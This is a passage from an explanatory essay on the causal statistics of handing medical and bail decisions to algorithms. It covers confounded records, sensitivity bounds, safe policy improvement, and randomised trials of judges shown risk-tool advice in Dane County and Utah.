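Treating most illnesses takes several decisions, and overruling someone once changes what they intend next. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, imagines a driver whose steering wheel contains a computer that senses which way he turns it and then decides which way the car goes. For a single turn, the computer can learn by recording his choice and then randomising the car's direction, as long as it senses his choice correctly and the road doesn't change in the meantime.

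Now suppose the computer can also change his turn signal. When he steers, he is then responding to a signal he may not have chosen. The computer can learn how to treat his steering in that situation, but it no longer observes what he would have done if it had never intervened. Similarly, a physician whose first prescription the system has overruled must form her next opinion about a patient who is taking a drug she didn't choose.

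The initiation regimes of Laurendeau and colleagues avoid this problem because nobody needs to know the physician's intentions after the system takes over. At each visit, the system either accepts her choice or overrules it, and it takes over the first time it overrules her.

An analyst finds the best time to switch by working backwards from the last visit. For that visit, she calculates the best treatment for each possible patient history and intended choice by the physician. For the visit before, she compares switching then with following the physician's choice and continuing to the last visit. She repeats this comparison for each earlier visit, back to the first. For some patients, it is best never to switch.

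Only the true best regime is guaranteed to do at least as well, on average, as both the physician and the best file-based rule. A regime the hospital estimates from limited data could do worse. To estimate the best regime at all, the hospital needs to have seen both options at each stage for every kind of history, and it needs the right kind of study.

A trial plus ordinary records is no longer enough, even with two treatments at each stage. Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate this with chronic back pain. The BEST trial randomly assigned 630 patients to either the drug duloxetine or self-care, and three months later to either exercise and manual therapy or a psychological therapy. Suppose a hospital wants doctors to make the first decision and the system to make the second. The hospital needs to know how well exercise would work for patients whom doctors had put on duloxetine and would next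 have sent to psychological therapy. The trial's duloxetine patients are a different mix of people because they got the drug at random. In ordinary records, the patients in question never got exercise.

Laurendeau and colleagues' solution is a trial that patients enter at different times. Everyone begins in ordinary care. At each decision, some patients enter the trial at random and receive randomly chosen treatments from then on, while the rest continue with their doctors. Results from patients who enter at a given stage show how each treatment works for everyone who has reached that stage. Results from those who enter one stage later show how each treatment works for patients whose doctors chose it. Subtracting the second result from the first, as in the clinic, gives the result for patients whose doctors would have chosen differently.

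This makes the trial larger, but not impossibly large. With five decisions and no recorded facts to tell patients apart, an ordinary trial has 32 sequences of treatment and this one has 63. There are on the order of 1,000 rules that use the doctor's intention at every stage. Some existing studies have a similar design. In one that Clare Relton and colleagues described in 2010, researchers followed 856 women aged 45 to 64, then offered a treatment to a random selection of those with troublesome hot flushes.

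Nobody has tried an initiation regime on the back-pain patients. The BEST trial didn't record what their doctors would have recommended, so Laurendeau and colleagues used invented data throughout: 630 simulated trial patients, 1,000 simulated patients in ordinary care, and 20,000 more on whom they tested the rules. These are the average scores when the data came from a trial with staggered entry, with higher scores meaning less pain:

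| Who decides | Original simulation | Modified simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 9.80 | 8.64 |
| Best rule from the file | 9.88 | 10.55 |
| Best initiation regime | 10.10 | 11.23 |

The initiation regime does better in both columns, slightly in the first and by more in the second. The simulations differ only in how the hidden factor alters the effects of the treatments, so the size of the gain depends on something the researchers chose. They also gave their estimation methods the correct form of the model, which a hospital wouldn't know. The pain scale behind the example stops at 10, so the scores don't correspond to anything a patient could report.

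### When the answer doesn't count

Every rule in this family needs honest, considered answers, at least while the system is still consulting people. Laurendeau and colleagues doubt that people will keep giving such answers once the system starts to overrule them. They report that preference trials have so far asked only about single decisions, and that nobody has yet run one that records intentions over a whole series. This means nobody has measured how quickly the answers get worse.

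One way to encourage careful answers is to act on some of them, as in a preference trial, where some people get the treatment they asked for. A doctor who doesn't know which of her answers will be used has a good reason to give each one carefully, because it might determine the patient's treatment. That reason lasts only as long as the experiment. Once the system uses her answers to choose treatments, she may again have a reason to misreport what she would have chosen.

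Another option is to observe the choice instead of asking for it. Raghavan and Bareinboim mention gestures that people make before they act, and Skalnes's computer detects the driver turning the wheel. The driver turns it in earnest because he expects the car to follow, but he may stop once he notices that the car often goes the other way.

The most convincing reply is to learn only from choices that took effect. Subtraction does this, since every choice in the hospital's records was a real prescription, and so does the trial with staggered entry. Someone must still ask the doctor once the rule is in use, but an initiation regime keeps that to a minimum. Her choices take effect until the switch, she can't be sure in advance which visit it will be, and nobody asks her afterwards, so at most one of her answers per patient doesn't take effect. The drawback is that the system can't use anything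 she notices after the switch.

A hospital that keeps asking the physician for her choice at every visit would have to watch for a decline in the success rate, which could mean that her habits had changed or only that her patients were sicker. To find out, the hospital could follow her stated choice at a random 5% of visits and see how those patients did. In the clinic, while she was still choosing badly, this would lower the success rate at a low hormone level from 85% to 82%, and an ethics committee might well refuse to approve a treatment that the hospital had good reason to think was worse.

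## What records of past decisions can prove about a system acting alone

A court that can't run such an experiment still has its files, which may cover hundreds of thousands of past cases. It would be convenient if those files could certify a system before anyone had to depend on it. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, show where the difficulty lies by splitting the value of a new rule into two parts:

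*V* = P(agree) × E[*Y* | agree] + P(disagree) × E[*Y* under the new rule | disagree]

The files contain the first part, but the analyst has to fill in the second, and the result can depend heavily on how she does it.

### One thousand defendants

Suppose judges released 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those missed court. A system would also release 700, but not quite the same ones:

| | Defendants | Would miss court if released |
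|---|---|---|
| Judges and system both release | 600 | 60 |
| Judges release, system jails | 100 | 45 |
| Judges jail, system releases | 100 | Unknown |
| Judges and system both jail | 200 | Unknown |

Under the system, there would be 60 missed court dates if all 100 defendants in the third row came back, and 160 if none did. The judges' total was 105, so the system does better only if fewer than 45 of those 100 would miss court. A bigger archive wouldn't settle which does better, because with a million defendants in the same proportions, the range would run from 60,000 to 160,000.

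One might expect the answer to depend on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly. Let a missed date cost 1 and a needless jailing cost ℓ. If *k* of the 100 would miss court, the system's total cost exceeds the judges' by

(1 + ℓ)(*k* − 45)

so the break-even point is 45 whatever ℓ is. This happens because the judges and the system release the same number of people. The width of the range does depend on ℓ. D'Amour gives the general form, which is (1 + ℓ) times the share of cases that people refused and the system would accept.

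The 200 defendants in the last row, whom both the judges and the system would jail, don't affect the comparison. A decision counts as correct here if it releases someone who returns or jails someone who would not have. The judges then made between 595 and 895 correct decisions, and the system would make between 585 and 885. Subtracting one range from the other gives a difference of anywhere from 310 fewer correct decisions by the system to 290 more. But the unknown outcomes for those 200 defendants add the same amount to both scores, so they cancel, and the range shrinks to between 110 fewer and 90 more.

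Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) build a general method on this cancellation in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. It requires no extra assumptions, but in this example the range still includes both answers.

### Assumptions that would settle it

An analyst can replace the range with a single figure by assuming that there are no unobserved confounders, that people tried every action on every kind of case, and that conditions will not change. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives an exact answer under assumptions like the first two, but only a range when the judge may have seen information that is not in the records.

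Records can't show that there are no unobserved confounders, because testing that assumption would require the outcomes that are missing. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call the assumption "fundamentally unverifiable". More detailed records make it more plausible, but never certain.

Doctors made this mistake with hormone replacement therapy. Women on the therapy seemed to have less heart disease, so doctors increasingly prescribed it as prevention. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, the therapy was associated with 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because heart disease had risen dangerously. Prescriptions later fell by 80%. A common explanation for the conflicting results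 is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, and the records didn't capture those habits.

The assumption that people tried every action on every kind of case, known as overlap or positivity, is easier to check. The analyst can count how many defendants of each recorded type the judges released and how many they jailed. But when the records hold dozens of facts about each defendant, nearly every defendant is unique, so she has to estimate the chance of release instead of counting. She also can't check overlap for types of defendants that only the judge could tell apart.

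Overlap tends to fail where people are most certain, because they always make the same choice in those cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* tests the consequences with 83,311 referrals to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. The researchers altered the data so that staff correctly dismissed every call except those most likely to merit investigation. A model trained only on investigated calls then did badly on the calls that staff had confidently dismissed, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal the problem. In the county's real data, the model and the staff mostly agreed about such calls.

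The proposed remedy treats the staff's verdict as the true outcome for any type of call they almost always dismiss. This works if their consistency comes from expertise, but if it comes from a shared prejudice, the model will learn that prejudice.

Stable conditions mean that future defendants resemble past ones and respond to a decision the same way whether a judge or a computer makes it. An analyst can check part of this by testing whether the files from 2020 predict what happened in 2024. But she can't tell from the files whether defendants would respond differently to a computer's decision, because judges made every decision on file.

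A county that uses another county's records needs further assumptions. Park and Lee work out what can be inferred about one environment from data on another when some of the causes differ, and often the result is again only a range. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses the case where the people who made the old decisions used unrecorded information and the new rule also has to work in a different population, using only the recorded facts.

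### How much hidden information it would take

If an assumption can't be tested, an analyst can ask how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis and trace it to the argument over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, but some hidden trait might have caused both the smoking and the cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the whole difference, and nobody could name a plausible candidate.

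A simple version for bail assumes a limit on how much riskier the jailed defendants were than released defendants with the same records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes this gap as a function of the recorded facts and turns any limits on it into a range for a rule's expected benefit. In the example, suppose released defendants with records like those of the 100 missed court 20% of the time. If judges had no useful hidden information, 20 of the 100 would miss court and the system's total would be 80, below the judges' 105. The system keeps its advantage as long as the jailed defendants were less than 25 percentage points riskier than released defendants with the same records.

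Kallus and Zhou limit the judge's odds of release instead. Odds compare the chance of release with the chance of jail, so a 75% chance of release is odds of three to one. Their limit, Γ, is the largest factor by which a defendant's true outcome could shift those odds:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of release given record and outcome) / (odds of release given record) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, judges knew nothing useful beyond the file. In this example, the limit puts the jailed defendants' rate of missed dates somewhere between 20%/Γ and 20% × Γ:

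| Γ | Of the 100, would miss court | System's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 13 to 30 | 73 to 90 |
| 2 | 10 to 40 | 70 to 100 |
| 3 | 7 to 60 | 67 to 120 |

The system certainly beats the judges' 105 as long as Γ is below 2.25. If hidden information shifted the odds by no more than Γ, the true total lies in the range, apart from sampling error. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting better data when it is wide.

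But analysts can't calculate Γ from the files. They often compare it with the influence of something recorded, such as an earlier missed court date, and argue that a judge's impression of a defendant is unlikely to matter more. This argument depends on a claim about judges that could be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that New York judges mostly responded to noise would support a low Γ there, though perhaps not in a small town where the judge knows the families.

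Jung and colleagues consider a range of possible strengths of hidden influence rather than a single limit. They give each strength a starting probability and use the data to rule out those that fit badly. They tested this method on artificial cases in which they knew every outcome, built from more than 150,000 real bail cases. Their estimates came close to the true effects under a variety of conditions. They also point out that an algorithm can rank defendants correctly by risk even when hidden information makes its risk estimates wrong. A system may therefore be close to the best possible even though no one can prove it from the court's records.

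Sensitivity analysis can also provide evidence against automation. Guerdan and colleagues applied their method to a programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients. Physicians had used a risk score to help them choose whom to enrol, and the proposed replacement would enrol people by predicted cost alone. Using a synthetic copy of about 48,000 patient records, the researchers asked what share of the exclusions were correct.

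Assuming a limit on hidden information, the algorithm alone did worse than physicians using the algorithm in every group examined except white patients under 65, where the range of possible differences included zero. Bounding the two policies separately would have shown a clear difference only among patients aged 65 and over. The algorithm alone also had the higher expected loss if missing a patient who needs care is ten times as bad as enrolling one who doesn't. The researchers don't treat these results as conclusive about the programme, since the data were synthetic and the analysis narrow.

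### What differences between judges add

Some ranges can be calculated with an instrument, without guessing how much judges know. An instrument is something that affects the decision and affects the outcome only through that decision. The judge a defendant happens to get can be an instrument, as it was for Kleinberg and colleagues in New York.

Suppose chance sends 100 similar defendants to each of two judges:

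- Judge A releases 90, and 18 miss court. If she had released everyone, between 18 and 28 would have missed court.
- Judge B releases 80, and only 5 miss court. If he had released everyone, the number would have been between 5 and 25.

The two groups are alike apart from chance differences, so both ranges must hold for both groups. The true number is therefore between 18 and 25, a narrower range than we could get from either judge's cases alone. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) extends bounds of this kind to any number of decision-makers and to outcomes with more than two values.

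These bounds hold no matter how much the judges noticed. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) shows the advantage in a simulation of 12,000 cases. With no hidden factor, ordinary methods agreed with the best possible rule 78–93% of the time, but they got worse quickly as the researchers made the hidden factor stronger. Methods based on an instrument stayed close to the best cautious rule, and their bounds remained correct, although they widened.

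The weak point is the assumption that judges affect the outcome only through their rulings. If lenient judges also explain the court date more carefully, their defendants may return more often for that reason, and the bounds will be wrong. If the ranges from different judges don't overlap, something is wrong, but the assumption can fail even when they do overlap.

### Changing only what is safe to change

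A court might not need to know how good a new rule is, provided it can be confident that the rule is no worse than what it does now. Safe policy improvement begins with current practice and departs from it only where the change would help under every explanation of the records that the analyst considers possible. It chooses the rule π that minimises

max over *m* in *M* of { *V*(current practice) − *V*(π, *m*) }

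where *V* is the policy value, with higher values better, and *M* is the set of all accounts of the missing outcomes that fit both the records and the analyst's assumptions. Current practice scores exactly zero here, because its results are on file. Since the method can always choose current practice, the rule it picks scores zero or less. So if the truth is somewhere in *M*, the new rule is no worse on average.

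Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, prove this for unlimited data. With limited data, the court can choose how small to make the chance of a worse result.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also give a worked example. An existing rule treats everyone who scores 10 or more, and nobody below. The treatment in fact helps everybody a little, but no one with a score under 10 has ever had it. If we assume that people with nearby scores respond similarly, we can infer a good deal from the results at 10 about people at 9, and less about people at 5. The safe rule extends treatment only down to 4, because the records can't rule out harm below that. It improves results by 2.5%, while treating everyone would have improved them by 4.2%. They prove that the improvement lost through caution can't exceed a measure of how much the records leave uncertain.

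One real example is a risk assessment tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. It adds up points for facts such as pending charges and earlier convictions, flags some people as likely to commit a violent crime, and recommends either release on a signature or cash bail. Because the formula is fixed, people with the same facts always got the same recommendation, so there was no overlap.

Using 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that Dane County could safely flag fewer people if it gave a low enough weight to a new violent crime. When the weight was high, the method kept the existing rule. It also kept the existing bail recommendations because the data were too noisy to support a change. A judge there still makes the decision, so the guarantee covers the tool's advice and not a system acting alone.

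Kallus and Zhou's version uses Γ to define the possible explanations. They tested it on the hormone therapy data, learning treatment rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and checking them on 13,594 in the trial. The outcome combined blood pressure with an assumed benefit of treatment, so the results aren't medical advice. Standard methods produced harmful rules, while for a variety of settings the cautious method found rules that improved on the baseline.

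"Safe" here means no worse on average by the chosen measure. A safe rule can still make things worse for some group of defendants, unless the analyst adds a requirement for that group.

A bail court that assumed nothing about hidden information and demanded proof from its records alone could approve changes that jail more people, but none that jail fewer. It knows that jailing the 100 riskiest released defendants would prevent 45 missed court dates and needlessly jail 55 people. It can't be sure that releasing the other 100 would be an improvement, because all of them might miss court.

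A sensitivity limit removes this bias but requires an assumption. If Γ is 1.5, at most 30 of the 100 would miss court, and releasing all 100 is an improvement as long as jailing someone needlessly is at least 43% as bad as a missed court date.

This approach also favours current practice when the evidence is inconclusive, which is hard to justify where current practice is bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention less conservative criteria, such as minimising the maximum regret. If the court adopts the system and all 100 miss court, it will have 55 more missed dates than under the judges. If it keeps the judges and all 100 would have returned, it will have 45 more than under the system. The court should still keep its judges by this criterion, but the margin is narrow.

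### The causal hierarchy theorem

The difficulty with the 100 defendants is an instance of a general result. Pearl's three levels of causal question were what we see, what happens if we act, and what would have happened otherwise. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that complete knowledge of one level is almost never enough to answer every question at the next.

Two courts could have identical records even if 20 of the 100 disputed defendants in the first would miss court if released, compared with 80 of 100 in the second. Adopting the system would lead to 80 missed court dates in the first court and 140 in the second, but an analyst could not tell from the records which court she was studying. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) states the theorem that for any causal model that fits the observations, there is always another that fits them equally well but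 gives different answers about interventions.

In *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), "almost always" means that the structural causal models in which one level determines the next have measure zero in the set of all such models. A model picked at random would have zero probability of being one of them. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves the stronger result that, without assumptions, records never determine the effects of all interventions. Exceptions exist only between the second level and the third, where a trial sometimes does determine what would have happened otherwise.

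A bigger archive or a more powerful learning program therefore can't replace causal assumptions. But the theorem applies only to data with no assumptions attached, and a modest assumption, such as that courts assigned defendants to judges at random, can be enough to answer a useful question. The theorem also shows only that such data can't answer *every* question at the next level. They can still answer some, and for many others they can narrow the answer to a useful range.

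### How many people a better system harms

The theorem applies to trials as well as records. A perfect trial with millions of patients might find that 50% recover without a drug and 60% recover with it. The drug is then better on average, but we can't tell from these results how many patients it harms, in the sense that they would have recovered without it but don't recover with it.

Anything from none to 40% is possible. These two populations of 100 patients would produce the same trial result:

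| | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50 | 10 |
| Recover only with the drug | 10 | 50 |
| Recover only without it | 0 | 40 |
| Don't recover either way | 40 | 0 |

In both, 50 recover untreated and 60 recover treated. Pearl names the familiar obstacle in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): nobody can go through the trial twice. In general, if *p*₀ is the success rate without treatment and *p*₁ the rate with it, the share harmed lies between

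max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) and min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

The same calculation applies when the "treatment" is replacing people with a system. If 50% of cases turn out well when people decide and 60% when the system does, the change could leave up to 40% of individuals worse off. *What's the Harm?* (2022) argues that even a change with no average effect can't be called harmless, and derives the tightest limits on the share harmed that a trial and the patients' recorded features allow.

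Recorded features can help a great deal. Suppose the trial's patients are of two equally common types. The first type recovers 10% of the time untreated and 30% treated, and the second recovers 90% of the time either way. The overall recovery rates are still 50% untreated and 60% treated, but the drug can now harm at most 10% of patients, because only 10% of the first type would have recovered without it and only 10% of the second type fail to recover with it.

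Knowing which choice a decision-maker intended can also help. In Zhang and Bareinboim's clinic example, either treatment succeeds for 55% of patients with a low hormone level, so an ordinary trial shows only that the drug harms between 0 and 45% of them. Among the half for whom the physician intends the drug, the success rate is 25% with the drug and 85% without it. The drug would therefore harm at least 60% of that half, which raises the lower limit for the whole group from 0 to 30%.

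Someone choosing a policy for a whole population may reasonably care only about the average. The number of people harmed matters more to a patient deciding whether to consent, or to a court deciding whether a particular person has a claim. If a hospital reports only a ten-point average improvement, neither can tell how often the new system causes harm that the old one would have avoided.

### After the human leaves

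Suppose the court adopts the system and dismisses its judges from bail hearings. Its records improve in one respect, because they have no unobserved confounders as long as the court stores every fact the system received. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* argues this for any program that learns from its own actions. Such a program can estimate what another action would have achieved in similar cases, but it still needs a causal model to answer questions in hindsight, such as whether a patient who died would have lived on the other drug.

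Analysts can learn from a program's records how another action would have turned out only if the program sometimes took that action in similar cases. If a court system releases every defendant who scores below a fixed threshold and jails everyone above it, the records from its first year will contain no released defendants with high scores. The new records have neither overlap nor the disagreement between judges that analysts had used as an instrument, so analysts can't tell from them whether the threshold is too strict.

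The court could restore overlap by releasing a small random share of the people the system would jail. Some of them would miss court or do something worse, and the court would have to defend releasing them at random. But it would also learn whether people above the threshold need to be jailed, which it could not learn from any amount of data about people below it.

Behaviour may change as well. Defence lawyers will learn which facts raise a score and contest those. Prosecutors, who choose the charges, may learn this too. Some adaptation could be welcome, because a defendant who knows that a missed court date will count against him next time has a reason to turn up. The size of these effects will vary between settings, and records made before anyone knew the rule can't predict it.

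The population shifts partly because of the system itself. A defendant it jails cannot show that he would have returned to court, so if he is arrested again, his file will still lack evidence that might have lowered his score. Outside changes, such as a recession or a new bus route to the courthouse, also alter the risks.

The comparison with people also goes out of date. The judges' 105 missed dates are from one year. If the system's total has risen to 120 three years later, the system may have deteriorated, or judges might have had 140 by then. The court can't tell which from its files, because they no longer contain any human decisions. For the same reason, it can't repeat Alur and colleagues' test of whether people have information the system lacks.

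A court could continue the comparison by sending a random 5% of cases to judges who don't see the system's recommendation. It would then have a current human benchmark, new records of what judges choose, and a few people who still know how to do the job. Like the hospital's 5% check on its physician, this would assign some people to the decision-maker the court believed was worse, and the court would have to decide how long it could justify that.

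## What randomised trials found about people, systems and the two together

A court can test software more safely by randomising whether a judge sees its recommendation before deciding than by letting the software decide randomly chosen cases. The judge still makes every decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, work out what such a trial can prove about the judge alone, the judge with advice, and the software alone.

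### The unknown total that cancels

Suppose chance splits 2,000 defendants into two equal groups, with these results:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and missed court | 105 | 100 |
| Released and came back | 595 | 620 |

As before, the judge makes a mistake when she releases someone who misses court or jails someone who would have come back.

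Let *R* be the number in each group who would come back if the judge released all 1,000. Nobody knows *R*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. Without advice, the judge needlessly jails *R* − 595 people and releases 105 who don't come back, so she makes *R* − 490 mistakes. With advice, she makes 100 + *R* − 620 = *R* − 520. The advice prevents 30 mistakes per 1,000 defendants, whatever *R* is.

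We know the exact difference in mistakes between the two groups, but not the number in either group. The results show only that *R* lies between 620 and 895, so the judge alone could be making anywhere from 130 to 405 mistakes.

If a needless jailing is ℓ times as bad as a missed court date, advice changes the total cost by

(1 + ℓ) × (change in missed dates) − ℓ × (change in releases)

which is −5 − 25ℓ here. D'Amour points out that organisations already tend to compare systems by how many people they accept and how many of those turn out badly. The formula tells them how to weigh those two figures against each other.

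This analysis requires no assumption about what the judge knows, which is a great advantage over working from old case files. It does assume that advice affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would be false if, for example, a defendant behaved differently because he had heard his score. It also assumes that advice in one case does not change the judge's decisions in other cases.

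### Why the software alone gets only a range

In this trial the software never decides a case, so some outcomes of its decisions are unknown. Suppose it would release 700 defendants in each group. Without advice, the judge released 600 of them, and 60 missed court. Any number of the other 100 might have missed court if released, so the total for all 700 would be between 60 and 160. With advice, she released 620 of the 700 in the other group, and 55 missed court, which gives a range of 55 to 135.

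The true number must fall within both groups' ranges, as it did with the lenient and strict judges, so it lies between 60 and 135. Compared with the judge alone, the software would make between 90 fewer mistakes and 60 more. If we used only the group without advice, the upper end would be 110 more. Adding the group with advice narrows the range, but we still can't tell whether the software or the judge alone is better.

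The method also works for software that had no part in the trial, as long as somebody can run that software on the trial's cases. A court could use a trial that ended years ago to test a model released this month.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool used in Dane County. They had earlier looked for safe ways to change it. The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the recommendation only in cases chosen at random.

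| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both choose release on a signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and tool both choose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool recommends cash bail, judge releases | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommends release, judge sets cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when she couldn't see it, and the recommendation was usually harsher. Showing her the recommendation reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points.

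The advice didn't measurably improve her decisions. For all three risks, her overall error rate was about the same with advice as without it, and so were her rates of needless cash bail and of releases that went wrong. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The tool alone would have set needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that the tool's overall error rate was clearly higher than the judge's for new violent crime, but the full sample was inconclusive for missed court dates and new crime in general. Among non-white defendants, the tool also did clearly worse on new crime in general. It didn't reliably identify more of the people who went on to miss court or commit new crimes.

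Whether the judge alone is clearly better than the tool depends on how bad needless bail is relative to the outcome it is meant to prevent. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, she is clearly better if it is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence. Below those values, neither is clearly better. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

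They also tested Llama 3, a large language model Meta released in 2024. They gave it the facts the tool used, described the competing risks and asked for a decision. It too set more needless cash bail than the judge, overall and in every group they examined. This result is limited evidence about current models, and nobody had trained Llama 3 on the outcomes of bail cases. But a stronger model given the same few facts would still have no information about what happened at the hearing.

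The researchers looked for the best simple rule for when the county should show the judge the tool's recommendation. That rule showed it only for people with fairly high scores and a warning of violence, and lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

These are interim results, which the 2024 version describes as an illustration of the method. The advice may also have worked through more than the bail decision. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the prosecution and defence could see the recommendation, so a defendant might have heard about it from his lawyer. The recommendation also covered how closely to supervise people after release, which the analysis of bail decisions leaves out.

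### Better decisions that might change nothing

According to Griffin and colleagues' summary of the county's final report, when the tool gave a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, releases on a signature fell from 58% without its advice to 45% with it. But 28% of all defendants in the advice group were accused of a new offence before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the group without advice. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ measurably between the groups either.

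They offer two tentative explanations. The tool's scores may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. Cash bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after release on a signature but not after low cash bail.

If that estimate is right, a judge could make far fewer mistakes by the trial's measure without preventing any crime. The measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released without it, even if he would commit the same crime after paying bail.

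### Utah, where the tool was more lenient

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from a second trial of the same assessment, in four Utah counties. The judges were much harsher than the tool. They set cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they couldn't see the recommendation, and in 46.1% when they could.

| Released without cash bail | Dane County | Utah |
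|---|---|---|
| Tool's recommendation, group without advice | 64% | 66% |
| Judge without advice | 75% | 18% |
| Judge with advice | 74% | 24% |

The tool recommended release about equally often in the two places, but the judges' release rates were very different. Some of that difference must reflect different defendants and local rules. Still, whether a tool is "harsh" depends heavily on which judges it is compared with.

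Utah's judges made this decision from written files, without a hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, the results of any criminal-history search they chose to run, and in half the cases the tool's output. Imai and colleagues obtained these files and used a language model to help analyse the officers' statements. They argue that the files therefore contain every factor that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome.

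That assumption is far more believable here than in a courtroom where the judge meets the defendant. It could still fail if a judge remembered someone from years earlier, or if the language model missed something important in an officer's statement.

The raw figures suggest that both the judges and the tool could tell some risky defendants from safer ones. When judges decided without the tool's advice, 9.8% of the defendants whom both would release were rearrested or cited within two years. The rate was 14.0% when only the judge was against release and 17.4% when only the tool was. But cash bail may have changed how defendants behaved, so these rates can't show whether the judge or the tool was right.

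### Scores that compare both options

Imai and colleagues propose replacing risk scores with what they call triage scores. A risk score estimates only what a person will do if released. A triage score also takes account of what he will do after cash bail, which puts defendants into four groups:

- **Safe:** no rearrest under either decision.
- **Preventable:** rearrest after release, but not after cash bail.
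- **Hopeless:** rearrest under either decision.
- **Backlash:** rearrest after cash bail, but not after release.

Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of rearrest if released, so a risk score gives them the same number. Cash bail would cut the first man's chance to 10% but leave the second's at 40%. If a crime counts as a loss of 1 and bail as a loss of 0.2, bail lowers the expected loss for the first man from 0.4 to 0.3 but raises it for the second from 0.4 to 0.6.

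The framework can also account for regret, for instance over setting bail for someone who would not have been rearrested without it. As with the drug that might harm some patients, an analyst generally can't tell how many people fall into each group. Imai and colleagues avoid needing these counts by assigning separate values to the outcome that happened and the outcome that would have followed the other choice, then adding them. The average value then depends only on how often each decision leads to rearrest, which they can estimate if their assumption about the files holds.

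In their specification, let *p*₀ be the chance of rearrest after release and *p*₁ the chance after bail. A crime after release costs 1, a crime after bail costs *k*, bail itself costs *c*, and *r* is the weight on regret. Rearranging their costs shows that bail is worthwhile when

(1 + *r*)(*p*₀ − *k* *p*₁) > *c* + *r*(1 − *k*)

An ordinary risk score corresponds to *k* = 0, which ignores every crime committed after bail. In that case, more regret always makes bail harder to justify. If crimes after bail count in full (*k* = 1), more regret makes bail easier to justify whenever it prevents crime, because the court also regrets releasing people whom bail would have stopped from committing a crime.

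The conclusion from the Utah trial depends on these values. Showing judges the tool made them more lenient, so the greater the harm assigned to imposing bail, the more often judges with advice do better than judges alone. Giving a little weight to regret over needless bail also favours the advice, but the effect weakens as that weight grows. For some values, the data don't show which arrangement is better.

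The values also determine how much cash bail the court should use. If bail itself, crimes after bail and regret all carry no weight, the court should set bail for anyone who might be rearrested after release. When crimes after bail do carry weight, the best simple rule can lead to much less bail than a risk score would, even if the weight on bail itself stays the same. Imai and colleagues leave the choice of values to decision-makers and haven't yet built a triage score for any court to use.

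### Which judges' overrides help

An average across judges can hide a few who are very good. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override a bail algorithm's recommendations. The researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, rather than a trial of advice, to estimate the missing outcomes. They then compared each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved.

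About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

This partly supports both those who want the system to decide alone and those who want to keep people for what they know. A court could let only its best judges override the software, but it would need many cases per judge to identify them, and some who looked good in last year's cases would have been lucky. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider research on courts and find that judges often override algorithms, that the algorithms' advice has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is little evidence on when overrides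 help.

### What earlier experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments outside the courts, published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

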